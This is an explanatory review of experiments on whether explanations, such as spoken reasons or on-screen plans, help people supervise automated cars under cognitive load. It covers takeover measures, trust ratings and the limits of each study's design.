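# Testing whether explanations help people supervise automated driving under cognitive load

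## Supervising an automated car, and what an explanation might change

An automated car can steer, brake and accelerate without a person's help for part or all of a trip. In most such cars, a person still has to catch the system's mistakes. This supervisor may sit at the wheel or work at a desk miles away. The job is awkward because the supervisor has little to do for long stretches, then faces a few seconds when a great deal depends on having noticed the right thing. Designers have proposed helping supervisors with explanations, such as a mark on the screen around the pedestrian the car is braking for, or a spoken notice before a lane change. Researchers run controlled studies to test whether such explanations make supervisors more reliable. The effect of an explanation is hardest to predict when the supervisor is partly occupied with something else, because it is also one more thing to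 attend to.

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) treats an explanation as a piece of information that gives a reason for an outcome in an intelligible form. For supervision, the word needs a slightly broader meaning that includes any information about what the system has detected, what it is about to do, or why, as long as it is more than a bare alarm.

### Who supervises in late 2026

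Engineers commonly classify automated cars on the scale of SAE, the Society of Automotive Engineers, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the car handles steering and speed while the driver watches the road the whole time and steps in when something goes wrong, even without a warning. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system despite its name. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that the version that reached its first customers in November 2026 still needs a driver who watches the road at all times. Mercedes-Benz has a similar system that can drive through city streets from start to destination, but the driver must pay attention and keep hands on the wheel, as DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. Some Level 2 systems allow hands-free driving, but the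 driver must still watch the road. Most drivers are likely to encounter this kind of supervision. In China, official data from July 2026 put the penetration of Level 2 systems in passenger vehicles at 70.5 percent, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

At Level 3 the driver may look away from the road but must resume control when the car issues a takeover request. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, for example, let drivers read emails on the motorway at up to 60 km/h. Electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that BMW planned to drop the system with the revised 7 Series in April 2026 and that Mercedes had shelved its own. The technology was expensive and worked in few situations.

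China is slowly moving the other way. One Level 3 product each from the carmakers Changan and BAIC won conditional approval in December 2025, and a second batch of pilots was under way by October 2026, according to *工信部装备工业一司郭守刚：L3级自动驾驶产品第二批准入试点工作正在进行* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. The Changan is limited to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing, and the BAIC car to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*. Volkswagen's permit covers only road tests. BYD has a permit for tests at up to 120 km/h, as TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported in December. In the United States, General Motors plans to introduce its eyes-off system on a 2028 Cadillac, according to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade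 IQ* (2026).

Some drivers, then, may read until the car calls on them, but they are few. Kim (2024) observes in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, that human-factors research on automated cars has concentrated on takeover situations. How quickly people respond to a takeover request is a poor guide to whether they would have noticed the problem without one, and at Level 2 they often have to notice it themselves.

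Safety drivers supervise automated cars for a living, sitting in a test car or robotaxi ready to take the controls. Motional, a robotaxi company backed by Hyundai, had safety drivers in Las Vegas from March 2026 and began removing them in December, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. California rules still require them in Tesla's robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*.

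An automated car with no driver inside may still rely on people working remotely. Tesla's remote operators can drive its robotaxis. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* relays a count of five collisions that followed a remote takeover, but Tesla does not disclose how often its operators step in, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff offer recommendations, which the driving system can accept or reject. A remote adviser mostly needs to understand why a car has stopped, whereas a Level 2 driver has a few seconds to understand why a car has not stopped.

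### One event, from hazard to action

In October 2025, a Changan car in assisted-driving mode hit a broken-down semi-trailer in its lane on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, killing a family of three. The system had failed to detect the trailer, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. The official investigation found that the main causes were over-reliance on the system and distraction. If no alarm sounded, this was a silent failure, in which the automation fails without a takeover request or alarm. A system can warn only about problems it can detect, so the US road-safety regulator is examining whether Tesla's software detects when glare or dust has degraded its cameras and then warns the driver, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still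 hitting police cars*.

In a simplified event of the same kind, a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, when a stationary trailer comes into view 180 metres ahead. The time budget, the time between the start of the event and the impending crash, is six seconds. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 64 metres, so if braking is the only way to avoid the crash, the supervisor has to start within roughly 3.9 seconds.

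In that time the supervisor has to notice the trailer and understand that it isn't moving and that the car isn't slowing down. They then have to decide whether to brake, swerve, or trust that the system will brake late, and move a hand or foot. People don't always follow this order, and may brake first and work out why afterwards.

Noticing and understanding are part of situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided into perceiving what is in the scene, comprehending what it means and projecting what comes next. A supervisor needs to be aware of the car as well as the road, and people lose track of something as basic as who is driving. Kim's on-road study, for example, found that drivers of a car with several levels of automation were confused about its modes. Awareness doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because someone can understand a scene perfectly and still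 pick the wrong action or move too late.

An explanation could help most clearly when the car has detected something the supervisor has missed. In *Explainability in Automated Driving*, Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian about to cross. The explanation is redundant and may add load if the driver has already seen the pedestrian, but it is safety-critical if the driver has not, because it lets them endorse the car's action or override it. This argument comes from a design framework and is not a measured result, but it complicates experiments because it implies that the value of the same message depends on where the person was looking.

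The trailer is a harder case because the car hasn't detected it, so no message can identify it. A display can show an empty lane where the trailer is, but the supervisor has to notice the difference by comparing the screen with the road at speed. A supervisor who looks only at the screen will be falsely reassured.

A display of the car's plan avoids part of this difficulty. Tesla's new screen view includes arrows for the turns the system is about to take, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*. An arrow into the wrong lane shows the error before the car moves, even if the screen doesn't show the cause. The supervisor can then start responding earlier, which may help more than any gain in understanding. In the trailer case, an arrow pointing straight ahead would help only a supervisor who already knew that going straight was wrong.

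Explanations also have drawbacks. Reading a text message for two seconds uses up about half of the 3.9 seconds above, during which the car covers 60 metres. An explanation helps only if it saves more time in noticing and understanding than it takes to absorb, or if it leads to a better decision. An explanation on a screen also draws the driver's eyes from the road, where the evidence of a silent failure is. Rakotonirainy and colleagues warn that a badly timed or overloading explanation may deepen a driver's confusion when something strange on the road has already disrupted their thinking.

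Over many uneventful miles, drivers can also come to trust the automation too much. Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, list over-trust, complacency and loss of situation awareness among the known risks of working alongside automation. Explanations may reduce over-trust by showing a supervisor where the system is weak, or increase it by making the system look more competent than it is. In Kim's simulator experiments, information about the automation raised drivers' trust and acceptance, but higher trust is good for safety only if the drivers had trusted the system too little before.

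### Why load makes the answer hard to guess

Cognitive load is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that current tasks take up. A driver who is planning a difficult conversation while watching the road is under more load than one who is only watching the road, even if both are looking at the same place. Experimenters usually raise cognitive load by giving people a secondary task to do while they supervise the car.

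Psychologists mostly treat mental capacity as several limited resources rather than one. In Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same resources, for example when both need the eyes or both need words, and less when one is visual and the other auditory. A spoken explanation therefore leaves the driver's eyes free but may interfere with a phone call, while an arrow on a screen competes with the road for visual attention. The separation is only partial, because tasks that use different senses and different codes (verbal or spatial) can still interfere when both require a decision.

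Load could therefore make explanations more useful or less. A preoccupied supervisor is more likely to have missed the hazard, so an explanation can tell them more, but they also have less capacity to take it in. Rakotonirainy and colleagues cite work by Avetisyan and colleagues in which explanations of what detected objects meant for the car's behaviour produced the highest trust but also increased mental workload, so an explanation can itself add to the load. Theory doesn't establish which effect is larger, so experiments have to, and the answer may differ between a spoken warning and a paragraph of text.

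### The claim as five premises

The claim being tested is that explanations help people supervise automated cars more reliably when they are under cognitive load. An experiment supports this claim only if five things are true.

1. The conditions differ only in the explanation. If the group with explanations also hears a chime before each hazard, the chime may have done the work.
2. The outcome measured is reliable supervision, that is, correct and timely intervention when the situation calls for it and restraint when it doesn't. Trust and acceptance are different outcomes, and both can rise while supervision gets worse.
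3. Load was really raised. Handing people a secondary task does not guarantee this, since they may find it easy or quietly neglect it.
4. The benefit holds under that load. An average over easy and demanding drives can conceal a benefit that exists only in the easy ones.
5. The result carries over to the road, where failures may be hours or months apart and supervisors have had plenty of time to stop expecting them.

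A study that falls short on one of these leaves the claim unsupported on that point, but does not show that explanations fail. A different study may supply the missing evidence.

Researchers usually support the fourth premise by using statistical analysis to estimate the effect of explanations at each level of load, and by using bodily signals, such as eye movements or heart rate, to infer the supervisor's state at the time. Both methods depend on the other premises. Even a carefully specified regression on trust ratings only estimates effects on trust, and a driver may look at the trailer for a long time without understanding that it is standing still.

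## What it means for an explanation to be available

The first premise requires that the conditions of an experiment differ only in the explanation. This is hard to check because researchers use the word "explanation" for very different things. *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a single colour word that told players of a computer game which coins to collect. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) uses it for three sentences played to drivers about another car's erratic lane changes, with a guess that its driver was ill or drunk. If one of these explanations helped people, that would be weak evidence that the other would too.

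### Content, timing, modality and specificity

A car that brakes for a pedestrian could announce what it is doing ("braking"), what it perceives ("pedestrian ahead"), why it is acting ("braking because a pedestrian is crossing") or what it plans ("stopping, then turning left"). Researchers label these messages inconsistently. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, call "Car is braking" a "how" message, although others call the same content "what" information. Their "why" message, "Obstacle ahead", only reports what the car perceives, but it works as a reason because the driver can connect an obstacle with braking.

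Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, sorted the content of explanations by Endsley's three stages of situation awareness. When a pedestrian was about to cross behind a bus, the simplest message was that the car had detected a running pedestrian. A fuller one added that the pedestrian intended to cross, and the fullest also gave a 90 percent risk of hitting them.

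A supervisor can check a report of what the car has detected against the road, and its plan against where it should go. Being told only that the car is braking gives them nothing to check, and they can already feel the braking.

An explanation must come before the car acts to change how the supervisor responds to that event; a later one can only prepare them for the next. University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers* describes a simulator experiment in which the car explained its plan before acting, explained it after acting, gave no explanation or asked for permission. Avetisyan and colleagues summarise the result as more trust when the explanation came before the action, but trust ratings don't measure how well people supervised.

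In 2018, Körber and colleagues tested late explanations with forty drivers, who each went through three takeovers in a simulator. Half of the drivers learned the reason for each takeover request only after the takeover. Bairy and colleagues report that this explanation came 14 seconds after the request. The drivers who received explanations felt more strongly than the others that they had understood the system and its reasons. Overall, the explanations raised neither trust nor acceptance, and trust among the drivers who received them fell after a takeover for roadworks. Bairy and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that a delay can improve situation awareness, but the gain was in the drivers' own sense of having understood, and a driver who feels well informed about the last takeover can still miss the next hazard.

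How early a message has to come depends partly on how long people need to act on it. In Bairy and colleagues' game, 17 players took 2.58 seconds on average to act on a colour word, and the researchers concluded that people need at least 3 seconds for a simple explanation. However, a colour word is an instruction rather than an explanation, and the players also had to steer a character between lanes, so the measured time includes more than comprehension. Even so, 3 seconds would take up most of the time available to the driver approaching the stationary trailer, who had about 3.9 seconds to start braking.

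An explanation's modality is the channel that delivers it, such as speech, text, a mark on the windscreen or a vibration. Its specificity is how much detail it gives. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) compared spoken explanations that mentioned a "vehicle" ahead with ones that named a van or a motorbike in *A transparency paradox?*. Specific descriptions give listeners more information to use, but also more to find fault with.

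Experimenters can rarely change one of these properties without changing others. When Koo and colleagues added the reason to "Car is braking", the message grew from three words to seven. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, the longer message would take 2.8 seconds instead of 1.2. The voice started about one second before the car braked, so the longer message would have ended about 1.8 seconds after braking began.

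The problem is worse in Wiehr and colleagues' experiment. Their example explanation is 35 words long in English translation and would take about 14 seconds to say. In one condition, it began right after the takeover request, 15 seconds before the driver had to be in control. If the German original took about as long, it filled nearly the whole handover. A poor result in that condition would be evidence against giving long explanations at the last moment, but wouldn't show whether a short one could help.

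### From offering an explanation to using it

An explanation is available if the supervisor could get it, for instance by pressing a button. It is presented once it appears on the screen or plays through the speaker. The supervisor may then not attend to it, or may attend to it without understanding it. Some supervisors get no further at each step, and a preoccupied supervisor is more likely to stop at an early one.

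Experimenters control only the first two steps. When they assign people at random to a car with explanations or a car without, the difference between the groups is the effect of offering an explanation. It is not the effect of using one. If the explanation does nothing for people who ignore it, the two are related simply:

effect of offering = share of people who take it in × average effect on those people

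If 40 percent of supervisors take in a message and brake half a second sooner because of it, the whole group brakes 0.2 seconds sooner on average. If load cuts the share to 20 percent, the average gain falls to 0.1 seconds, even though the message is just as useful to anyone who takes it in. The average gain would fall by the same amount if 40 percent still took it in but each gained half as much. A designer would make the message easier to notice in the first case and easier to use in the second, but can't tell from the group averages alone which case applies.

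The formula also assumes that a message has no effect on people who don't take it in, which is often false because the message can still distract them. Researchers can't fix this by comparing people who read the message with people who didn't, because those who read it may have been more attentive or less busy to begin with.

The effect of offering an explanation is the right measure for a carmaker deciding whether to install a display, because the carmaker can't make drivers take the explanation in. But when offering an explanation doesn't help, finding out why requires some measure of whether drivers took it in.

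Avetisyan and colleagues came closest to such a measure. They showed videos of an automated car to 340 people online, in six groups that received explanations and one that did not. Each of the six groups received one of the three levels of content, either as text or as text with a voice. The researchers paused each of six videos and asked what was in front of the car, what called for attention and what might need attention next. Every level of explanation raised scores well above those of the control group, and adding a voice raised them slightly more. Scores did not differ reliably between the three levels.

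The quiz probably overstates how aware people were of the road. In the training video, the correct answer to the question about attention was the pedestrian's intention to cross the street, and an explanation in another video was worded almost identically. If the other questions followed that pattern, people could have answered from the explanation without seeing any pedestrian. High scores would then show that they read the explanation, but a supervisor also has to notice when the explanation doesn't match the road.

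All the other outcomes were ratings, including the higher trust and workload mentioned earlier, which appeared only with the middle level of content. The viewers watched and read without driving or doing a secondary task, so a driver on the phone would presumably take in less.

A driver can attend to a message and understand it without being helped by it. One driver in Wiehr and colleagues' study recalled knowing from the beep that it was time to take over, then forgetting to do so because the explanation was distracting.

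### What the control group gets

The simplest design compares an explanation with no explanation, but this changes several things at once. A spoken explanation makes a sound, which alerts people, and it lasts for some seconds. A visual one changes what is on the screen. If people with explanations respond faster than people without, any of these could be the cause. The table shows which causes different comparisons would not rule out if the real message were "Braking, cyclist ahead".

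| What the comparison group gets | What could explain a better result with the real message |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Being alerted, hearing a voice, the length of the message or its meaning |
| A beep at the same moment | The voice, the length or the meaning |
| A message in the same voice and of the same length, but with no information about the event, such as "Driving assistance on" | The meaning |
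| A wrong explanation, such as "Braking, lorry ahead" | Help from the true content, harm from the false content, or both |

A wrong explanation is useful mainly as a test of whether people listen to the words. If supervisors do equally well with the true message and the false one, they were probably reacting to the sound. If they do worse with the false one, the words matter, but the size of the gap doesn't show how much the true message helped. Researchers also need the uninformative message to measure that.

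Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations, which are uninformative, had positive effects similar to those of real ones. Higher ratings are therefore poor evidence that people used the information in an explanation, and experiments on supervision need a placebo as much as drug trials do. None of the driving experiments described here included a true placebo.

Koo and colleagues did more than most researchers by comparing kinds of message and scoring people's driving as well as their attitudes. Sixty-four students, 16 in each of four groups, drove a 12-kilometre simulated course in a car that braked by itself when debris or a jaywalker appeared. Before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking", one heard "Obstacle ahead", one heard both in a single sentence, and one heard no message. All four groups also heard a braking sound whenever the car braked, so "Car is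 braking" was partly redundant.

The researchers counted collisions, speeding, red lights, missed stop signs and drifts over the edge of the road, and timed the drive. The messages made a statistically significant difference only to drifting. Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" drifted over the edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Hearing only "Obstacle ahead" made no difference compared with silence. Adding the reason seems to have offset the harm from an unhelpful message, but this does not show that reasons make people drive better in general.

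The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The reported test value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, slightly above the printed 0.01. If the messages had no effect and the six measures were independent, with one test per measure, a result this strong would appear on at least one measure in about 6 percent of experiments.

Koo and colleagues suggest that the combined message produced the highest cognitive load of the four conditions, but they did not measure workload. Avetisyan and colleagues later cite this conjecture as a finding. The task also differed from supervision, because the students steered the whole way and the automation only braked for them. When they drifted over the edge, the error was in their own driving, and the car made no errors for them to catch.

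Wiehr and colleagues separated the effect of a reason from the effect of an early warning. Their 23 drivers played a number puzzle on a tablet while the simulated car drove towards a construction zone. In every condition, a beep 15 seconds before the zone was the takeover request. Each driver experienced four versions once:

- the beep alone
- a generic notice 15 seconds before the beep, asking them to watch the road and expect a request
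- the beep followed directly by an explanation
- the notice and the explanation, both before the beep

Drivers ranked the four, with 1 as the best. The beep alone had an average rank of 3.61, the beep with an explanation 2.83, the early notice 1.87, and the early notice with an explanation 1.70. Adding the notice reliably improved the ranking with or without an explanation, but adding an explanation to either the beep or the notice did not. The difference between 1.87 and 1.70 could easily be due to chance. If the researchers had compared only the beep alone and the early notice with an explanation, they would have found a large preference for the second and might have attributed it to the explanation.

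The notice contains useful information about when the request will come, so it is not a pure placebo. The explanation may also have increased time pressure, which drivers rated at 2.48 on a 20-point scale with the notice alone and 5.35 with the notice and explanation together, though the researchers do not report a separate test of this pair. They had planned for 48 participants before the pandemic closed the university, and a study of 23 people with one trial per condition could easily miss a modest benefit. They filmed the takeovers but reported only rankings, interviews and ratings of trust and workload, so the experiment does not show whether an explanation made anyone take over sooner or better.

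### Wrong explanations and vague ones

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) held the driving constant and changed only whether the explanation was true. In an online study, 232 people watched nine short driving scenes, each in three versions. When the car slowed for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist crossing. The worst version also gave the wrong action, merging right instead of slowing down. The three explanations were nearly the same length and used the same voice and dashboard display, which removes most of the differences that confound other comparisons.

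Confidence in the car's driving ability fell from 5.16 out of 10 with accurate explanations to 3.68 when the explanation gave a wrong reason, and to 2.84 when it also described the wrong action. The share of answers in favour of relying on the car fell from about 37 percent to 24 percent and then 16 percent. Among explanations that described the wrong action, confidence was about half a point lower when that action would have caused a crash if the car had taken it.

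The researchers call it surprising that viewers gave lower ratings to driving that had not changed. But this seems a sensible way to judge any driver, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may have poor perception in general, even if it braked correctly this time.

Viewers also saw each scene three times, which made the errors easy to spot. The experiment shows that people listened to the explanations, but it doesn't show that accurate explanations are better than none, because it measured only ratings and had no version without an explanation.

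Omeiza and colleagues studied errors that a vague explanation can hide. Thirty-nine people wearing virtual-reality headsets rode as passengers through three drives of about four minutes. The explanations on one drive were abstract, with "traffic sign" used for any traffic light and "road user" for any pedestrian. The other two drives had specific explanations. On one, 1 of 22 explanations was wrong, and on the other, 12 of 24 were. A typical error was to describe a green light as switched off.

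Passengers felt about equally safe with abstract explanations and with specific ones that had rare errors, rating their safety at 4.89 and 4.93 on a seven-point scale. With frequent errors, the rating fell to 3.86 and anxiety rose. Passengers also pressed a button when they felt confused, anxious or unsafe, on average 1.6 times with rare errors and 4.9 times with frequent ones. They could not take control, so the researchers asked whether they had wanted to. This desire was stronger with frequent errors than with abstract explanations, but not reliably stronger than with rare errors.

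Besides having different explanations, the drives each followed a different route and lasted between 256 and 330 seconds. None of the drives was silent. The researchers also tracked where passengers looked, but their table and discussion are inconsistent about which drive drew people's gaze furthest from the reference, so we can't tell from the gaze data whether passengers attended to the explanations.

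Hiding a harmless error may be kind to a passenger, but a supervisor needs to know about it. One passenger on the drive with frequent errors reported wanting to look at the buildings but watching the road instead, to be sure the car was making the right decision. This is one comment, not a measured effect, but watching the road is what a supervisor should do when the car's account of it is unreliable.

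### Explanations that teach driving

In *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load*, Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024) measured real changes in how people drove, a result that could be mistaken for evidence that explanations help supervisors. They taught 41 novices to drive on a simulated racetrack. Everyone drove, watched an AI driver complete four laps and then drove again. Three groups heard or saw explanations during two of those laps, and a control group watched the same laps without any. The main measure was how closely people followed the racing line, the fastest path around the track.

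Two of the three groups improved significantly more than the control group, by about 0.3 metres. One had only heard where to position the car, and the other had seen the line projected on the track and heard the reasons for it. The third group, which heard both the positions and the reasons, did not improve significantly more than the control group, and its members described the amount of information as overwhelming. Everyone saw the same driving, so comparison with the control group is a good way to isolate the effect of instruction.

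But the researchers took all their measurements after the explanations had stopped, so they were testing what people had learned. The learners' job was to copy a driver that was right, while a supervisor has to catch a driver that is sometimes wrong. Learners who trusted the coach most moved closer to the racing line than those who trusted it least, but a supervisor who trusted the car that much might stop checking it.

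### When the explanation shares the car's mistake

In most of these experiments, people who knew the truth about the scene wrote the explanations. A real car has to generate its explanations from what it perceives, and if it could mention the trailer, it could usually brake for it. If the car in an experiment drives towards a hazard while correctly naming it, the supervisor is getting information that a real car would usually lack in that situation, so any benefit would be an argument for better sensors.

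Some errors do show up on the display. A display of the plan can reveal a planning mistake, like the arrow into the wrong lane. A display can also show how uncertain the car's perception is. Omeiza and colleagues cite work by Kunze and colleagues in which showing this uncertainty at the edge of the driver's vision reduced workload and improved takeovers. If the display labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, anyone looking at the pedestrian can see the mistake. The dangerous case is when the car fails to detect something and registers no uncertainty, because the display then looks just as it would on an empty road.

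Good explanations can make this case worse. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 100 moments, and the display marks 99 percent of hazards and never marks an empty road. When the display is blank, the chance of a hazard drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. A supervisor who relaxes when the display is blank is reasoning correctly and will nearly always be right, but the car needs a supervisor precisely for the hazards that the display misses.

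To test this, researchers would have to let the same perceptual error determine both the car's driving and its explanation, then compare supervisors who receive that explanation with others who receive a beep, an uninformative message or nothing. Neither experiment does this, because Omeiza and colleagues deliberately kept their errors from affecting the driving, and the car in Kaufman and colleagues' videos always drove well. In both, people lost confidence in a car that drove well but explained itself badly. A supervisor facing a silent failure has the opposite problem, because the car drives badly while its explanations sound right. One of Omeiza and colleagues' passengers felt that the car understood its surroundings better when it used general words such as "vehicle", because its explanations were then correct.

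## What counts as reliable supervision

A supervisor whose car hasn't detected a trailer can fail by doing nothing, by braking too late or by swerving into the next lane without looking. They can also fail when nothing is wrong, by braking hard for a trailer standing safely off the road. Testing the second premise requires measuring whether explanations make all of these failures rarer. Most experiments measure something narrower, such as how quickly people respond to a takeover request, or something else, such as how much they trust the car.

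### The common measures and what they leave out

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | Time from the request, or from the start of the event, to the supervisor's first action | Whether the action was right, and anyone who never acted |
| Takeover success | Share of events in which the supervisor took control in time and avoided a crash | How narrow the escape was |
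| Quality of control | How hard people brake and how much they swerve after taking over | Whether they needed to take over at all |
| Minimum time to collision | Smallest margin to the obstacle during the event | Other dangers, such as a car close behind |
| Missed failures | Share of failures without a timely intervention | How often people intervene for no reason |
| Needless interventions | Share of harmless events in which people intervene | How many failures people miss |

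Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary trailer 60 metres away has a time to collision of two seconds. The smallest value during an event shows how close in time the car came to a collision, but estimating crash risk from it requires further assumptions.

Researchers use different start and end points to measure takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines the end point as the driver's first conscious input, which in practice usually means turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, takeover time ends when the driver presses a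 "takeover" button. A driver who presses the button after 1.5 seconds, looks around and starts steering after 2.5 seconds would have a different takeover time under each definition.

Studies also differ in when they start timing the driver's response. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) started timing after a talking robot had finished asking the driver to take over, which excluded the time spent listening to the request. In a silent failure there is no request, so researchers have to start timing when the hazard comes into view or the car begins to go wrong. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, point out that the lack of standard measures makes it hard to combine findings.

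### Why a faster takeover can be a worse one

According to Liang and colleagues' review, drivers tend to take over fastest when they have the least time, but they then control the car poorly, partly because they overreact. With more time, they take over more slowly, drive more steadily and have fewer accidents. Beyond a certain point, extra time helps little, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

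A good experiment gives everyone the same time budget, so a faster response leaves more time to spare, though the extra time may not matter. The driver approaching the trailer had about 3.9 seconds to start braking. Someone who brakes after two seconds stops 30 metres further from the trailer than someone who brakes after three, but both stop in time. The faster takeover is more dangerous if the driver saved that second by not checking for traffic before swerving.

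How quickly drivers take over and how well they then drive may also depend on different things. In Liang, Kästle and colleagues' *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), 57 drivers each faced nine takeovers in a simulator. The researchers used estimates of each driver's situation awareness and spare mental capacity to predict ten measures of performance. Drivers with better awareness responded sooner, whereas spare capacity mattered more for how well they drove afterwards. These predictive relationships don't prove that raising awareness would speed anyone up. If they are causal, though, an explanation that improves awareness but uses up capacity could lead to quicker takeovers and worse driving.

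In *Designing Transparency for Automated Driving* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2025), 54 participants sat in a simulated car whose interior lighting turned yellow and then red as the car became less certain. Some also saw a line of text when the light turned red, such as "Dense fog area, visibility too low". In two of the eight events, a takeover alert followed, giving them three seconds to respond. People who had seen the text took over sooner and kept a longer minimum time to collision, but their position in the lane varied more.

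The researchers suggest that being more aware of the risk left people with less capacity for steering, but those who saw the text did not report a higher workload. A simpler explanation may be that some of the sideways movement came from drivers safely steering around a stopped car in the fog. A researcher who had measured only lane position would have concluded that explanations did harm.

The evidence is also weaker than the p-values suggest. The published statistics imply that the researchers analysed 84 takeovers from at most 54 people as if each came from a different person. Two takeovers by one driver provide less information than one takeover from each of two drivers, and the p-value for lane position, 0.047, was already just under the 0.05 threshold. Some drivers also took over before the alert. They were supervising well, but a takeover time measured from the alert doesn't properly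 reflect that.

*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a dataset published in August from a simulator study of 64 people, suggests the opposite. The study compared a basic interface with an explanatory one in a Level 3 car. The explanatory interface did not significantly reduce takeover time for planned takeovers (p = 0.295) or unplanned ones (p = 0.340). But people steered more steadily with it, with 46 percent less variation in the car's sideways speed and 58 percent less in the steering angle.

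A non-significant result doesn't mean explanations had no effect on takeover time. If half the participants used each interface, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least 0.7 standard deviations. In the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the standard deviation of takeover time is often about one second, so this study could easily have missed an improvement of half a second. At 108 km/h, a car covers 15 metres in that time.

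The steadier steering is good evidence that the explanatory interface changed how people drove, not just how they felt. Whether it made them safer depends on what they had to do, since gentle steering is a good sign on a clear road but a bad one if the driver needed to avoid something. These were also Level 3 takeovers, so the result is weak evidence about silent failures.

In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, the slower drivers may have been the more careful ones. Thirty people took two simulated drives with a talking robot. Everything the robot said was accurate for half of them, while one in three pieces of information was wrong for the other half. Takeover time averaged 1.54 seconds with the accurate robot and 2.45 seconds with the inaccurate one. The researchers suggest that people who doubted the robot checked the road before acting, although they did not record where anyone looked.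 If that is right, drivers used the extra 0.9 seconds for checks that a supervisor should make. The delay would be worthwhile if they had ten seconds to take over, but could be fatal if they had only three.

Taylor and colleagues also varied how the robot gave its reasons. It stated them unprompted on the first drive, but on the second, drivers had to ask, and nine of the thirty never did. Takeover time hardly differed between the two drives. But everyone took them in the same order, so practice could have hidden a difference. There was also no drive without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations speed up or slow down takeovers compared with a takeover request alone.

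### Feeling aware and being aware

Trust and satisfaction don't show whether a driver is supervising reliably, because a driver can trust a car that is about to hit something or like a display that has misled them. They are still worth measuring, since a driver who finds the explanations annoying may switch them off. They are also easier to measure than supervision because a questionnaire takes a few minutes and everyone fills it in.

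In the 64-person study, trust and perceived safety were higher with the explanatory interface before, during and after the task, by more than 1.4 standard deviations. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the average person with explanations trusted the car more than about 92 percent of those without. The dataset's description suggests that explanations may have helped by "calibrating appropriate trust", which means bringing trust into line with how reliable the car is. But higher trust at every stage is just as consistent with too much trust as with the right amount.

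People are also poor judges of how much they have noticed. In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) showed 225 people online a one-minute video of an automated car approaching roadworks on a motorway. Eight groups of 25 saw a takeover request 11 seconds before the video ended. The request had four levels of detail, each shown with or without a spoken message. The first gave only the request and a countdown. The second added the reason, "Roadwork ahead", the third added facts such as the distance and the speed limit, and the fourth also highlighted important objects in the scene. A ninth group saw no request, as in a silent failure.

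Afterwards, the researchers asked participants four factual questions: how many people were at the roadworks, what the speed limit was, what colour the car in front was and whether their own car had overtaken a truck. Participants also rated their own awareness. Those who saw the most detailed display, without a voice, rated their awareness at 22.5 on a standard scale, compared with 16.0 for those who saw no request. Both groups averaged 1.72 correct answers.

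The bare request had a similar effect on confidence. People who saw it on screen were more confident that they could have taken over and steered through the roadworks, at 4.44 out of 5 compared with 3.24 for people who got no request. They answered fewer questions correctly, with an average of 1.16 compared with 1.72, though this difference could be due to chance. People who saw the request with the reason added also averaged 1.16.

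The groups clearly differed only on the question about the speed limit. Two of 25 people answered it correctly when the display gave just the reason for the request, compared with 16 of 25 when it included the limit. The display had shown the second group the answer, as the explanations probably did in Avetisyan and colleagues' quiz.

Low scores don't prove that these people would have driven badly, because steering through roadworks doesn't require knowing the colour of the car in front, and no participant took over the driving during the experiment. Colley and colleagues did show that a request or a display can make people feel much better informed even when they have noticed no more of the road.

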